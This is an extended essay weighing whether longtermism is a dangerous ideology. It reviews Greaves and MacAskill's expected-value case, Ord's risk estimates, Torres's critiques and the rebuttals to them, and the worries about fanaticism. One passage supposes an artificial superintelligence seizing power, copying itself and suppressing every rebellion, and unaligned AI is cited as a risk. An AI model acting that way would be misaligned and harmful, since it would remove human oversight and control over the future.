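# Is longtermism a dangerous ideology, or do its critics caricature it?

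## What do longtermists claim?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call it a dangerous ideology. Its defenders reply that these critics misquote longtermist texts and misdescribe the view.

Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford, helped found the movement around 2009. Much of its early work concerned global poverty. Effective altruists compared charities by what each achieved per dollar, and malaria bednets ranked near the top. These comparisons use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has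 an expected value of ten lives. Longtermists apply the same arithmetic to people who may live thousands or millions of years from now.

Hilary Greaves, who directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from 2017 to 2022, and MacAskill give the most rigorous defence of longtermism. PhilPapers, an online bibliography of philosophy, lists their paper *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the canonical statements. The paper names two forerunners. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued in 2003 that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. He based this on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Nick Beckstead, in a 2013 doctoral thesis, started from somewhat broader assumptions and argued that what matters most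 is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory.

Bostrom also gave the field its central term, existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, comparably bad loss of humanity's future. A war that killed billions would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild fully.

The word "longtermism" covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use the modest definition, on which the long-term future is a key priority, which leaves room for others. Strong longtermism holds that the most important thing about what we do today is its effect on the far future. Someone who wants more money for pandemic defence, partly for the sake of people in the year 5000, can accept the modest claim and reject the strong one.

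### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill's main thesis is about which options are best, and it takes a further argument to show that anyone has a duty to choose them. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The decisions they have in mind are how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to pick. The far future begins about a hundred years from now. They judge benefits by what we know at the time of choosing, so a sensible gamble that fails still counts as a good option. Near-term benefits can be large under the thesis, as long as the available long-term benefits are many times larger.

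One premise is that the future could contain a very large number of people. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the simplest version of the calculation. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which would contain 10¹⁷ lives. At a 0.1% chance, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion.

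Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. The estimate is that high because it includes space settlement and digital minds, which they count as lives if such minds are conscious and matter as much as we do. The largest scenarios dominate the calculation. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with readers who distrust a case built on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they rerun their figures with 10¹⁸ lives and with 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes no space settlement and no digital minds.

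A vast future matters to our decisions only if we can affect it, and the effects of most actions seem to fade. Greaves and MacAskill respond that some conditions of the world, which they call persistent states, tend to last for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is the obvious example. Another is rule by an artificial superintelligence that seized power or inherited it from a dictator, since it could copy itself indefinitely and watch for every rebellion. If the world may soon settle into one such state or another, slightly changing the odds between them now has an effect that does not fade.

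The argument also requires that a life in the distant future count as much as a life today. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley express this as the claim that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest yearly discount on future wellbeing would defeat their argument. They report that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject such a discount, though economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% endorsed a zero rate.

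Given these premises, Greaves and MacAskill compare what $100 buys. Their near-term benchmark is bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The other rows give the expected number of additional future lives, or benefits of equal value.

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
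| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid row shows how the estimates are calculated. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km wide strikes in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such a strike would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction and that advance warning would reduce that chance by 5%. Finding all the remaining asteroids of that size would cost at most $1.2 billion. On these figures, the spending lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. That reduction is tiny, but multiplying it by the number of future lives gives a large expected benefit. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems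 would reduce it by 1%.

On the lowest estimate, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets. Pandemic preparedness falls just short, and asteroid detection falls short by a factor of several hundred. NASA's original asteroid survey, which cost $71 million by 2012, does better in hindsight, at 0.05 lives per $100 even on the lowest estimate, but that survey has already done the most cost-effective work. So if a reader sets aside galaxies and digital minds, the case rests on AI.

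That row also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of what AI safety work achieves. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious compared with the median answer of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They then assume that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The 1% figure is their own judgement and isn't supported by any survey.

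On the lowest estimate, the AI figure is 4,000 times the bednet figure, so bednets do more good only if $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than about 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill regard assumptions that pessimistic as unreasonable, though they grant that this is contentious. The margin allows for large errors in the size of the effect, but not for the possibility that well-meant work makes things worse. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to treat success as no more likely than backfiring. They may be right, but they also give the best example for the other side. Longtermists in the Middle Ages would not have thought of bringing forward the scientific revolution, and might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence.

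Preventing extinction is enormously valuable only if the absence of future happy people is a great loss, and many philosophers deny that it is. The AI row doesn't depend on this premise, because in its scenarios a large population exists either way and the work affects how well those lives go. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can therefore reject the asteroid and pandemic rows and still accept the AI row. Greaves and MacAskill say the weakest points of their case are the cost-effectiveness numbers, our ignorance of long-run effects, and the worry about fanaticism, which in decision theory means giving up a sure, large good for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one.

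### Ord's more moderate case

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord reaches a similar practical priority without relying on an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction but also, for example, a permanent global tyranny.

"Potential" can be understood narrowly or broadly, though. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that in the broad sense common in this literature, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never settled space. Most people would not call that a catastrophe, and some of the dispute with Torres depends on this difference in usage.

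The book's best-known estimate is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) presents this as the chance of extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord put unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. AI, where Greaves and MacAskill found no hard evidence, therefore accounts for more than half of the total. These are one informed person's best guesses, as Ord acknowledged. In a passage reproduced in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warns readers not to treat them as precise or fully objective, since they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

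Ord returned to the estimates in a talk in February 2024 and did not issue new ones. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, explained that the original figures were heavily rounded and that "none of them have moved that far". He did say which way the risks had gone:

- Climate risk was down. Emissions were no longer on the worst of the standard pathways, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
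- Nuclear risk was up, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last major US–Russian arms treaty close to expiry.
- Pandemics and AI were mixed. In AI, Ord set fiercer racing between companies against much greater attention from governments.

*The Precipice* is moderate partly because of its moral argument. Ord appeals to the interests of people alive now, whom a catastrophe would kill, and to a debt to the past generations who built what we would be throwing away. He also appeals to prudence as a virtue that a civilisation can have or lack, and to the possibility that ours is the only intelligent life in reach. A reader who rejects total utilitarianism can still find a reason here to prevent catastrophe. If the risk is anywhere near one in six, concern for one's own children is reason enough, and the trillions of later people only add to it. But the lower the true risk, the more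 the case depends on those later people.

In the book, Ord is also cautious about prescribing what the future should contain. His first goal is "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. The next is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out which values to pursue before it does anything irreversible. Bostrom argued for space settlement from one theory of value in his 2003 paper, whereas Ord would leave that decision to people who have had longer to think.

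### Minimal and expansive longtermism

This leaves open how much longtermism would demand. Greaves and Christian Tarsney, a philosopher then at the University of Texas at Austin, took up that question and distinguished two versions of strong longtermism.

On the minimal version of longtermism, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers put significantly more resources into reducing a few technological risks, such as those from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. This might take less than 2% of world output, and spending beyond that might do no more good than buying bednets. On this version, the far future has no bearing on most decisions.

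The expansive version adds three claims. The first is that there are very many ways to improve the far future, most of them unrelated to those few risks. The second is that effects on the far future determine which option is better in nearly every choice that nearly everyone makes. The third is that both of these would remain true for decades even if more than half of world output were already spent on improving the far future.

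Greaves and Tarsney say the standard argument supports only the minimal version. It covers a handful of risks, a donor or official with uncommitted money, and the value of the next dollar at today's low level of spending. Greaves and MacAskill say they "aren't sure" that strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term work.

The expansive version requires more premises. Greaves and Tarsney examine one route to it, which they call the "many levers" argument. On this argument, an expensive breakfast leaves you with less to save, which very slightly lowers economic growth and so has some effect on the long-run future. Because that future is so big, the tiny effect outweighs the pleasure of the breakfast. They find this suggestive but inconclusive. David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the editors of the Oxford volume, argues that most decisions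 are not like this.

Greaves and Tarsney offer a simple model of spending on existential risk reduction, in which each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit. Assuming the world now spends 0.001% of its output on this, about $1 billion a year, the ideal share is about 0.25% if the next dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much. Both ratios have supporters among longtermists.

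The table of lives per $100 is hard to reconcile with the modest end of this range. Its lowest figure for AI safety is 4,000 times the benchmark. At that ratio, the model implies spending half of world output on risk reduction, and at the main estimate, practically all of it. Greaves and Tarsney call the evidence for the model far from conclusive, and returns might well fall faster than it assumes. Still, for anyone who takes the published numbers at face value, minimal longtermism is closer to expansive longtermism than it looks.

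Greaves and Tarsney describe what longtermism might look like at its most extreme. Most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, farms grow enough rice and beans to feed them, and there is little healthcare because the money does more good elsewhere. They think this is somewhat less plausible than a future in which the best protection against catastrophe is good government and a prosperous, educated public, partly because real people would burn out or revolt if asked to live that way. They also point out that ranking outcomes by value does not by itself oblige anyone to bring about the best one.

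Greaves and Tarsney write that some authors and organisations endorse the expansive view or seem from their actions to believe it. Their evidence is fairly weak. They cite the website of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking adviser that listed longtermism among its core values. This shows that Longview accepted the broad label, but not what it thought about half of world output. Bostrom came closer to the expansive view in a 2013 paper, where he argued that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He gave no figures for what the available measures would cost or achieve.

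## Do Torres's charges match what longtermists wrote?

In *Against longtermism*, an October 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres recalls publishing a book in defence of the general idea of longtermism four years earlier. By 2021 they considered it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". They had made much of the same case that July in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs.

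Torres thinks future people matter as much as people alive now, but objects to making the fulfilment of humanity's "potential" the supreme aim. Torres describes that potential as subjugating nature, maximising economic output, replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species, settling the universe and filling it with happy simulated people. Present suffering seems minor next to an aim that large. Torres asks readers to choose between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might one day live in our supercluster of galaxies. That fraction is ten billion people, so a longtermist has to choose to benefit them. Torres fears that people who believed in such a paradise would commit atrocities to reach it, as believers in earlier utopias did.

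Two longtermists replied point by point. Avital Balwit, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered both 2021 essays and accused Torres of quoting selectively. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, answered a short book in which Torres made many of the same charges. Belfield conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are valid, but denied that they apply to newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's.

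### What "potential" means

Belfield's division fits what longtermists have written about humanity's potential. In *Understanding ‘longtermism’*, an August essay for Salon, Torres (2022) traces how Bostrom's idea of existential risk changed. In 2002 it covered anything that would stop us creating a posthuman civilisation. A year later Bostrom implied that it also covered failing to settle space and simulate vast populations. Later he tied it to "technological maturity", which Torres glosses as complete control of nature and the highest possible economic productivity.

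Ord's wording commits him to much less. Belfield points out that if humanity chose, after reflection, to stay on Earth unenhanced, it would not necessarily have destroyed its potential in Ord's sense. Balwit adds that Bostrom and Ord warn against permanently closing off radical change, which is different from requiring it. In *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's “Against longtermism”*, an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute argues that Torres confuses longtermism with one brand of technological utopianism, but grants that some early and well-known longtermists arguably overemphasized that brand.

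So Torres is wrong to present simulated posthumans as the goal of longtermism as a whole. But Balwit goes too far in calling transhumanism, the project of re-engineering human beings, a fringe view among longtermists. Bostrom founded the field's best-known institute and is one of the most prominent living transhumanists. Greaves and Tarsney also found that a broad sense of "potential" is common in the literature, and humanity has to settle space to fulfil its potential in that sense.

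### Bostrom on priorities and massacres

In both 2021 essays, Torres quotes a line from Bostrom's 2003 paper that makes reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The original sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", because Bostrom was working out what one moral theory implies. According to Balwit, he isn't even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. Torres misquotes the sentence by leaving out its opening words, which makes a conditional claim look like Bostrom's own view.

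Restoring the words only partly helps Bostrom, because in 2013 he came close to making the same ranking himself. He also warned altruists not to waste their resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres, not Bostrom, gives global poverty relief as an example of such a project, but Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work did much to inspire effective altruism, read the remark the same way and called it "harsh language".

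Balwit extends the defence to Greaves and MacAskill, who she says work through versions of total utilitarianism before relaxing that assumption. They do, but they relax it to show that their conclusion survives. In their abstract, reprinted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”*, they describe the case as "quite robust" to changes in moral assumptions and add that a corresponding duty plausibly follows "even by non-consequentialist lights". Critics can therefore fairly attribute the conclusion to them without limiting it to utilitarians.

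Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity could recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres leaves out, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Balwit concludes that longtermism makes existential catastrophe seem worse without making any other disaster seem less bad.

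That is a good answer to the charge of callousness, but it doesn't settle where the money goes. On a fixed budget, money goes to preventing the outcome judged far worse, however bad everyone agrees the other one is. Torres objects to this use of money as well as to the attitude. Still, some of the most chilling material in the essays is Torres's own. It was Torres, paraphrasing the cosmic view, and not Bostrom, who wrote that a climate disaster killing three-quarters of humanity would be like a 90-year-old having stubbed his toe at the age of two.

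In another passage, Bostrom calculates that, on one assumption about the size of the future, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres infers that the right thing would be "to sacrifice billions of living human beings". The passage Torres quotes compares the value of two good deeds and contains no proposal to kill or abandon anyone. Belfield accepts that this version of the argument is very counterintuitive but says longtermism can do without it. If the risk is one in six and good policy could remove a noticeable part of it, the case for reducing it doesn't have to rely on such tiny changes.

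Torres supports the worry by quoting Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who asked what political leaders might excuse if they took Bostrom's numbers seriously. Häggström supports longtermism, which Torres notes with some puzzlement in the Aeon essay but omits from the Current Affairs essay. His support doesn't weaken the question, but Balwit reports that he resents how Torres used the quotation.

### Rich countries, poor countries and race

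The passage that has damaged longtermism most comes from Beckstead's 2013 thesis. Beckstead writes that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a rich country is about as important as saving one in a poor country. But he adds that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving lives there may have larger "ripple effects" on the future. He therefore finds it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal. Torres quotes all of this, including the condition that other things are equal. Another critical essay, *Philosophy Against the Present*, quotes the conclusion without that condition.

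The dispute is therefore about what follows from the passage. Torres introduces it as the claim that we should care more about people in rich countries. Balwit correctly replies that Beckstead, in this passage, gives every life the same worth in itself and compares only the knock-on effects of saving it. She also notes that other things are not equal, since a donation goes much further in a poor country. If saving a life cost a hundred times as much in a rich country, the knock-on effects would have to be a hundred times larger before Beckstead's reasoning changed where anyone should give, and Beckstead gives no such figure there.

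Beckstead's own conduct is also good evidence that he didn't mean the passage as advice to abandon the poor. In 2010 he joined Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, when it dealt only with global poverty. As a graduate student on about $20,000 a year, he gave thousands of dollars to that cause. A reader can still object to the passage because, at equal cost, its reasoning would favour saving the person whose country is more productive. Many people would reject that even as a tie-breaker.

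Torres treats Greaves less fairly. Greaves said in a 2020 interview that there was a clear place for transferring resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still". In the Current Affairs essay, Torres presents this as an endorsement of Beckstead's view. In the August 2022 essay, Torres says the "something else" is transferring wealth in the opposite direction. Greaves's quoted words don't support that reading. The alternatives to bednets that she and MacAskill discuss in their paper are asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

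Torres also uses Beckstead's passage to make the gravest accusation in the Current Affairs essay, that longtermism may support "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy". Ansley, a legal scholar, uses the term for a social system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, even if no one intends it. Torres names Ansley but does not explain this definition, and most readers will take "white supremacy" to mean the belief that white people are superior. Beckstead does not express that belief or mention race in the passage.

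The charge is at least arguable in Ansley's sense, because a policy of favouring richer countries would favour whiter ones on the whole. But it needs evidence that longtermists adopted such a policy, which one paragraph in a thesis doesn't provide. Belfield accepts that longtermists may end up funding scientists and charities in rich countries, but replies that the intended beneficiaries are future generations, who have no vote and no voice. He finds it ironic to call their advocates supremacists. His reply doesn't settle who gets to speak for those generations. A 2020 survey that Torres cites found that 76% of effective altruists were white and 71% were male.

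Direct evidence of racism from one of the field's founders emerged later. In 1996 Bostrom, then a student, wrote to a transhumanist mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in the same email. Torres found it in the list's archive. In January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself and apologized. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He declined to take a position on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, saying this was outside his expertise. Many readers thought this spoiled the apology.

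The email is evidence about Bostrom himself. He wrote it six years before he published on existential risk and two decades before anyone used the word "longtermism", and no step in the argument about future lives depends on it. It can still give readers a reason to look harder at his published work on intelligence and population. Torres had already pointed to an example in August 2022. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children than the talented. Bostrom added that evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. Even so, the entry is better evidence than the email of what early writing on existential risk contained, because it is part of that writing. Ord's 2020 list of risks has no such entry.

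### The first hundred years and the climate

Torres has better evidence in a line from the 2019 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. They wrote that when evaluating actions, we can often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, because "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers". The line was deliberate, since MacAskill (2019) describes the same procedure in *'Longtermism'*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. He proposes looking at the effects after 1,000 years, then using the short-run effects to decide among the best options.

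The later version of the paper starts the far future at about 100 years and considers near-term benefits alongside far-future ones, which sounds less dismissive. But the procedure still follows from the thesis. If every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, you can narrow the options by their far-future effects first without losing any that are near-best overall.

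Torres leaves out the scope of Greaves and MacAskill's thesis, which covers only certain decisions about money and careers. A commenter on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a 2021 forum post, makes the related point that the paper concerns how to use the time and money you have already set aside for impartial good, and doesn't address how much that should be. Another commenter replied, in effect, that the wording makes the paper easy to misunderstand on this point. Vaden Masrani also found the draft alarming, and warned in *Against longtermism* (2020) that by adjusting the numbers one could use such reasoning to "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever".

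Climate change will do much of its damage in those first centuries, and Torres expects longtermists to neglect it. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on existential risk. Tallinn said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Ord also considers the existential risk from climate change low, at 1 in 1,000.

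Balwit replies that Torres conflates questions of values, fact and wording. She argues that someone can think climate change is horrific and worth fighting, yet not call it existential because they doubt it will permanently end civilisation. Calling one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't imply that murder is acceptable. She also notes that Torres never argues that climate change meets the definition of an existential risk.

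Balwit says longtermists give to other causes because climate work already has a lot of money. By her figures, philanthropists give it $5–9 billion a year, and governments and companies spend hundreds of billions, while all longtermist causes receive roughly $200 million a year. A donor can want the world to spend more on climate and still think the next dollar does more good elsewhere, so longtermists' giving doesn't prove they are indifferent to climate change, though they and their critics do disagree about priorities. Balwit believes that almost all longtermists want society to spend much more on climate change, but she offers no survey to support this. Torres quotes an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who agreed that existential risk was much more important, but worried that the movement might lose credibility by failing to appreciate how severe climate change is.

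In 2022 Torres added that MacAskill wants to leave coal in the ground so that survivors of a collapse can burn it to industrialise again. MacAskill does make that argument, but the passage Torres quotes begins with another reason, that a warmer world may make recovery harder. Torres presents the fuel argument as if it were MacAskill's whole reason for burning less coal.

### Is the moderate version marketing?

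Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, a September essay for Salon, further argues that the mild longtermism of *What We Owe the Future* is a version marketed to the public. If true, this would weaken many of the replies. MacAskill calls the long-term future "a" key priority in the book, but his paper with Greaves defends the much stronger view.

The main evidence is MacAskill's 2019 post about how to define "longtermism". He had first proposed the strong definition but now recommended the weak one, for the reasons Torres reports: the weak version appeals to the public and to policymakers, the strong one would meet "a lot of pushback", and wide acceptance of the weak one would achieve most of what he and his colleagues wanted. Torres is right to call this an argument about persuasion.

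Torres omits the rest of the reasoning. MacAskill compared the weak version to environmentalism and feminism, which claim that something is important but not that it is always the most important thing. The philosophies he could think of that do make the larger claim were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to emulate. It is also hard to argue that he concealed the strong view, since he named it "strong longtermism" and defined it in the post, then argued for it with Greaves in a public paper.

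Torres says that MacAskill described himself as most "sympathetic" to the strong definition and thought it "probably right". Neither phrase appears in the text of the 2019 post. MacAskill presumably does find the case attractive, since he co-wrote *The case for strong longtermism*, but that doesn't show how far he would act on it. In the 2021 forum discussion, one participant insisted that no key researcher wanted to put everything into long-term causes and that even the most committed would leave about 20% of resources for near-term ones. Others in the discussion disagreed. One wrote that it would make sense to "deprioritize basically all the non-longtermist things" if the movement had not made implicit promises to the outside world.

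Torres has a stronger case on digital minds. Simulated people make up much of the enormous future population in the 2021 paper, yet MacAskill writes almost nothing about them in his book except that they might be used as workers. When a reader on Reddit asked why, MacAskill answered that he had really wanted to discuss the topic and "just ended up not having space". Torres suspects he feared it would sound too strange, but acknowledges that this is a guess.

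Some effective altruists were uneasy too. In the discussion of *My take on What We Owe the Future*, one reader argued that if digital minds are essential to how leading longtermists think about the future, public outreach should include them, however off-putting they are. The review itself raises the concern that newcomers will feel "bait-and-switched" when they discover that most people in the movement rank AI risk first, many by a large margin. Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future* reports that MacAskill's allies thought the book's priorities didn't match what most longtermists were doing.

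Torres makes a similar accusation against Ord, with less evidence, claiming that he chose one in six because those are the odds of Russian roulette, alarming enough to attract money but not so alarming that people give up. Torres contrasts this with an estimate by the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of human extinction at perhaps one in tens of millions or less. The two figures measure different things, since Ord's also covers catastrophes that people survive. The gap is still vast, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's precise number, but it isn't evidence that Ord chose his to raise money.

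## Could longtermist reasoning justify serious harm, and did it at FTX?

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Even if critics quoted every longtermist text correctly, they could still ask what someone who took the arithmetic literally might do. Greaves and MacAskill test their own argument with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people you could have saved will die. This is the worry about fanaticism, which Greaves and MacAskill consider one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

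One of their replies is that avoiding fanaticism has bad consequences of its own. They rely on a 2020 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who construct a chain of gambles that starts with a sure and fairly large benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly smaller chance of success and a much bigger prize, say a chance 1% lower and a prize ten times larger. Any single step looks like an improvement, since a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people seems better than a certainty of saving 1,000. But after about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is one in a trillion. If every gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first, and accepting that is fanaticism.

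One way to avoid this conclusion is to reject a step in the argument and say that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and that it can make the better choice depend on distant matters the choice doesn't affect. You could also deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but that is hard to accept too. Every option has a problem, but that doesn't make fanaticism right. Greaves and MacAskill describe research on alternatives as embryonic and hold their own view tentatively.

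They also reply that the chances in their argument aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. By their estimate, $1 billion of AI safety spending has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times larger. They concede that the case is less clear for a single donor. Someone who contributes $10,000 of that $1 billion buys a one-in-ten-billion chance. (The paper prints $10 billion at this point, which does not fit its result.)

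It is hard to treat the donor and the society differently, though, because a hundred thousand such donors together give the $1 billion. If each refuses because the odds are too long, society misses a chance that may have been worth taking. The weaker part of the reply is the figure of one in 100,000, because it is the product of two numbers that Greaves and MacAskill chose without hard evidence.

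### Doubts about the size of the stakes

Cluelessness is the worry that we can't tell which of our actions would make the far future better. Greaves and MacAskill think the unforeseeable effects of everyday choices cancel out. A shopping trip may change who exists centuries from now, but the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. They think AI safety work is different because it aims at a particular effect and is more likely to achieve it than to backfire.

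*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) gives reasons to be less confident in long-range predictions. Forecasters do worse the further ahead they look, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts reaching beyond a century that could be used to test their skill at that range.

David Thorstad objects in *The scope of longtermism* that estimates of the number of future people may shrink substantially once we allow for other existential risks. Preventing one catastrophe saves a vast future only if no later catastrophe destroys it. The large estimates therefore depend on what philosophers call a time of perils, in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low.

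As a rough calculation, suppose the risk stayed at Ord's one in six in every century. Humanity would then last about six centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is 60 billion lives, less than a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. On their figures for AI safety, $100 would save the equivalent of 0.06 lives instead of 100, only about twice what bednets achieve. Someone who accepts Ord's total should probably also accept his 1 in 10 for AI in place of their 0.1%, which raises the result to 6 lives. AI safety would then save 240 times as many lives as bednets for the same money, rather than tens of trillions of times as many.

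Longtermists can answer that nobody knows the risk will stay high. If 10¹⁴ people would live if it soon fell to almost nothing, even a 1% chance of that would bring the expected number of lives back up to a trillion. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson is persuaded by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Thorstad. But this answer puts nearly all the value in an unlikely scenario, and the less likely the scenario, the closer the argument comes to fanaticism. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his own models, that the case for longtermism may depend either on plausible but non-obvious claims about the world or on a tolerance for fanaticism.

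Other critics deny that it is a loss if future people never exist. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for Boston Review in 2022 and defended the intuition that creating a happy person is morally neutral. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions who never exist add nothing to the loss. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on counting them as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill add that it would hold even if the future were bad overall, because making a bad future less bad is still worth doing.

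### From what is best to what people ought to do

For the step from the best options to a duty to choose them, Greaves and MacAskill offer what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. It has two premises:

- You ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious side-constraint applies. A side-constraint is a moral rule, such as the ban on killing innocents, that limits what you may do for good results.
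- The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.

It follows that people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If strong longtermism is true, that means an option that is near-best for the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill intend this argument for readers who are not consequentialists. Most of them already accept that lesser rules may be broken when enough is at stake. Few people agree with Kant that you may not lie even to save a friend's life. Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to each of a great many people can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would also have made only a tiny difference to any one other person, and may still have had a duty to fight. They acknowledge that this example doesn't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people, as a choice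 between the near and far future might. Thorstad notes that the duty also weakens as the long-term benefits shrink, so his doubts about the numbers matter here too.

The exemption for serious side-constraints is the best answer to Torres. Unlike giving to AI safety instead of bednets, killing or defrauding people violates these constraints, so the argument doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to do so.

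In footnote 38, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the guillotine would be justified if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences. They answer no, for two reasons. They think rules against such serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, or at least that an expected benefit isn't enough to override them. They also think some harmless option would almost always do a similar amount of long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

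A strict consequentialist doesn't accept the appeal to rules, and sees rules against killing and lying as useful habits that a good enough result can justify breaking. This matters in practice because many effective altruists are utilitarians. Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, puts the share at 70% or more. The word "nearly" also allows exceptions. If high enough stakes can override a rule, a future of 10²⁴ lives looks like the case in which they would.

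The remaining claim is that a harmless option almost always exists. Olle Häggström, whose worry about political leaders Torres quoted in 2021, describes a case designed to rule one out. The head of the CIA tells the president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where this person is. A president who decided by expected lives saved might destroy the whole country. On the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 million lives. Germany has about 84 million people, so even on that estimate the attack seems to save more lives in expectation than it would take.

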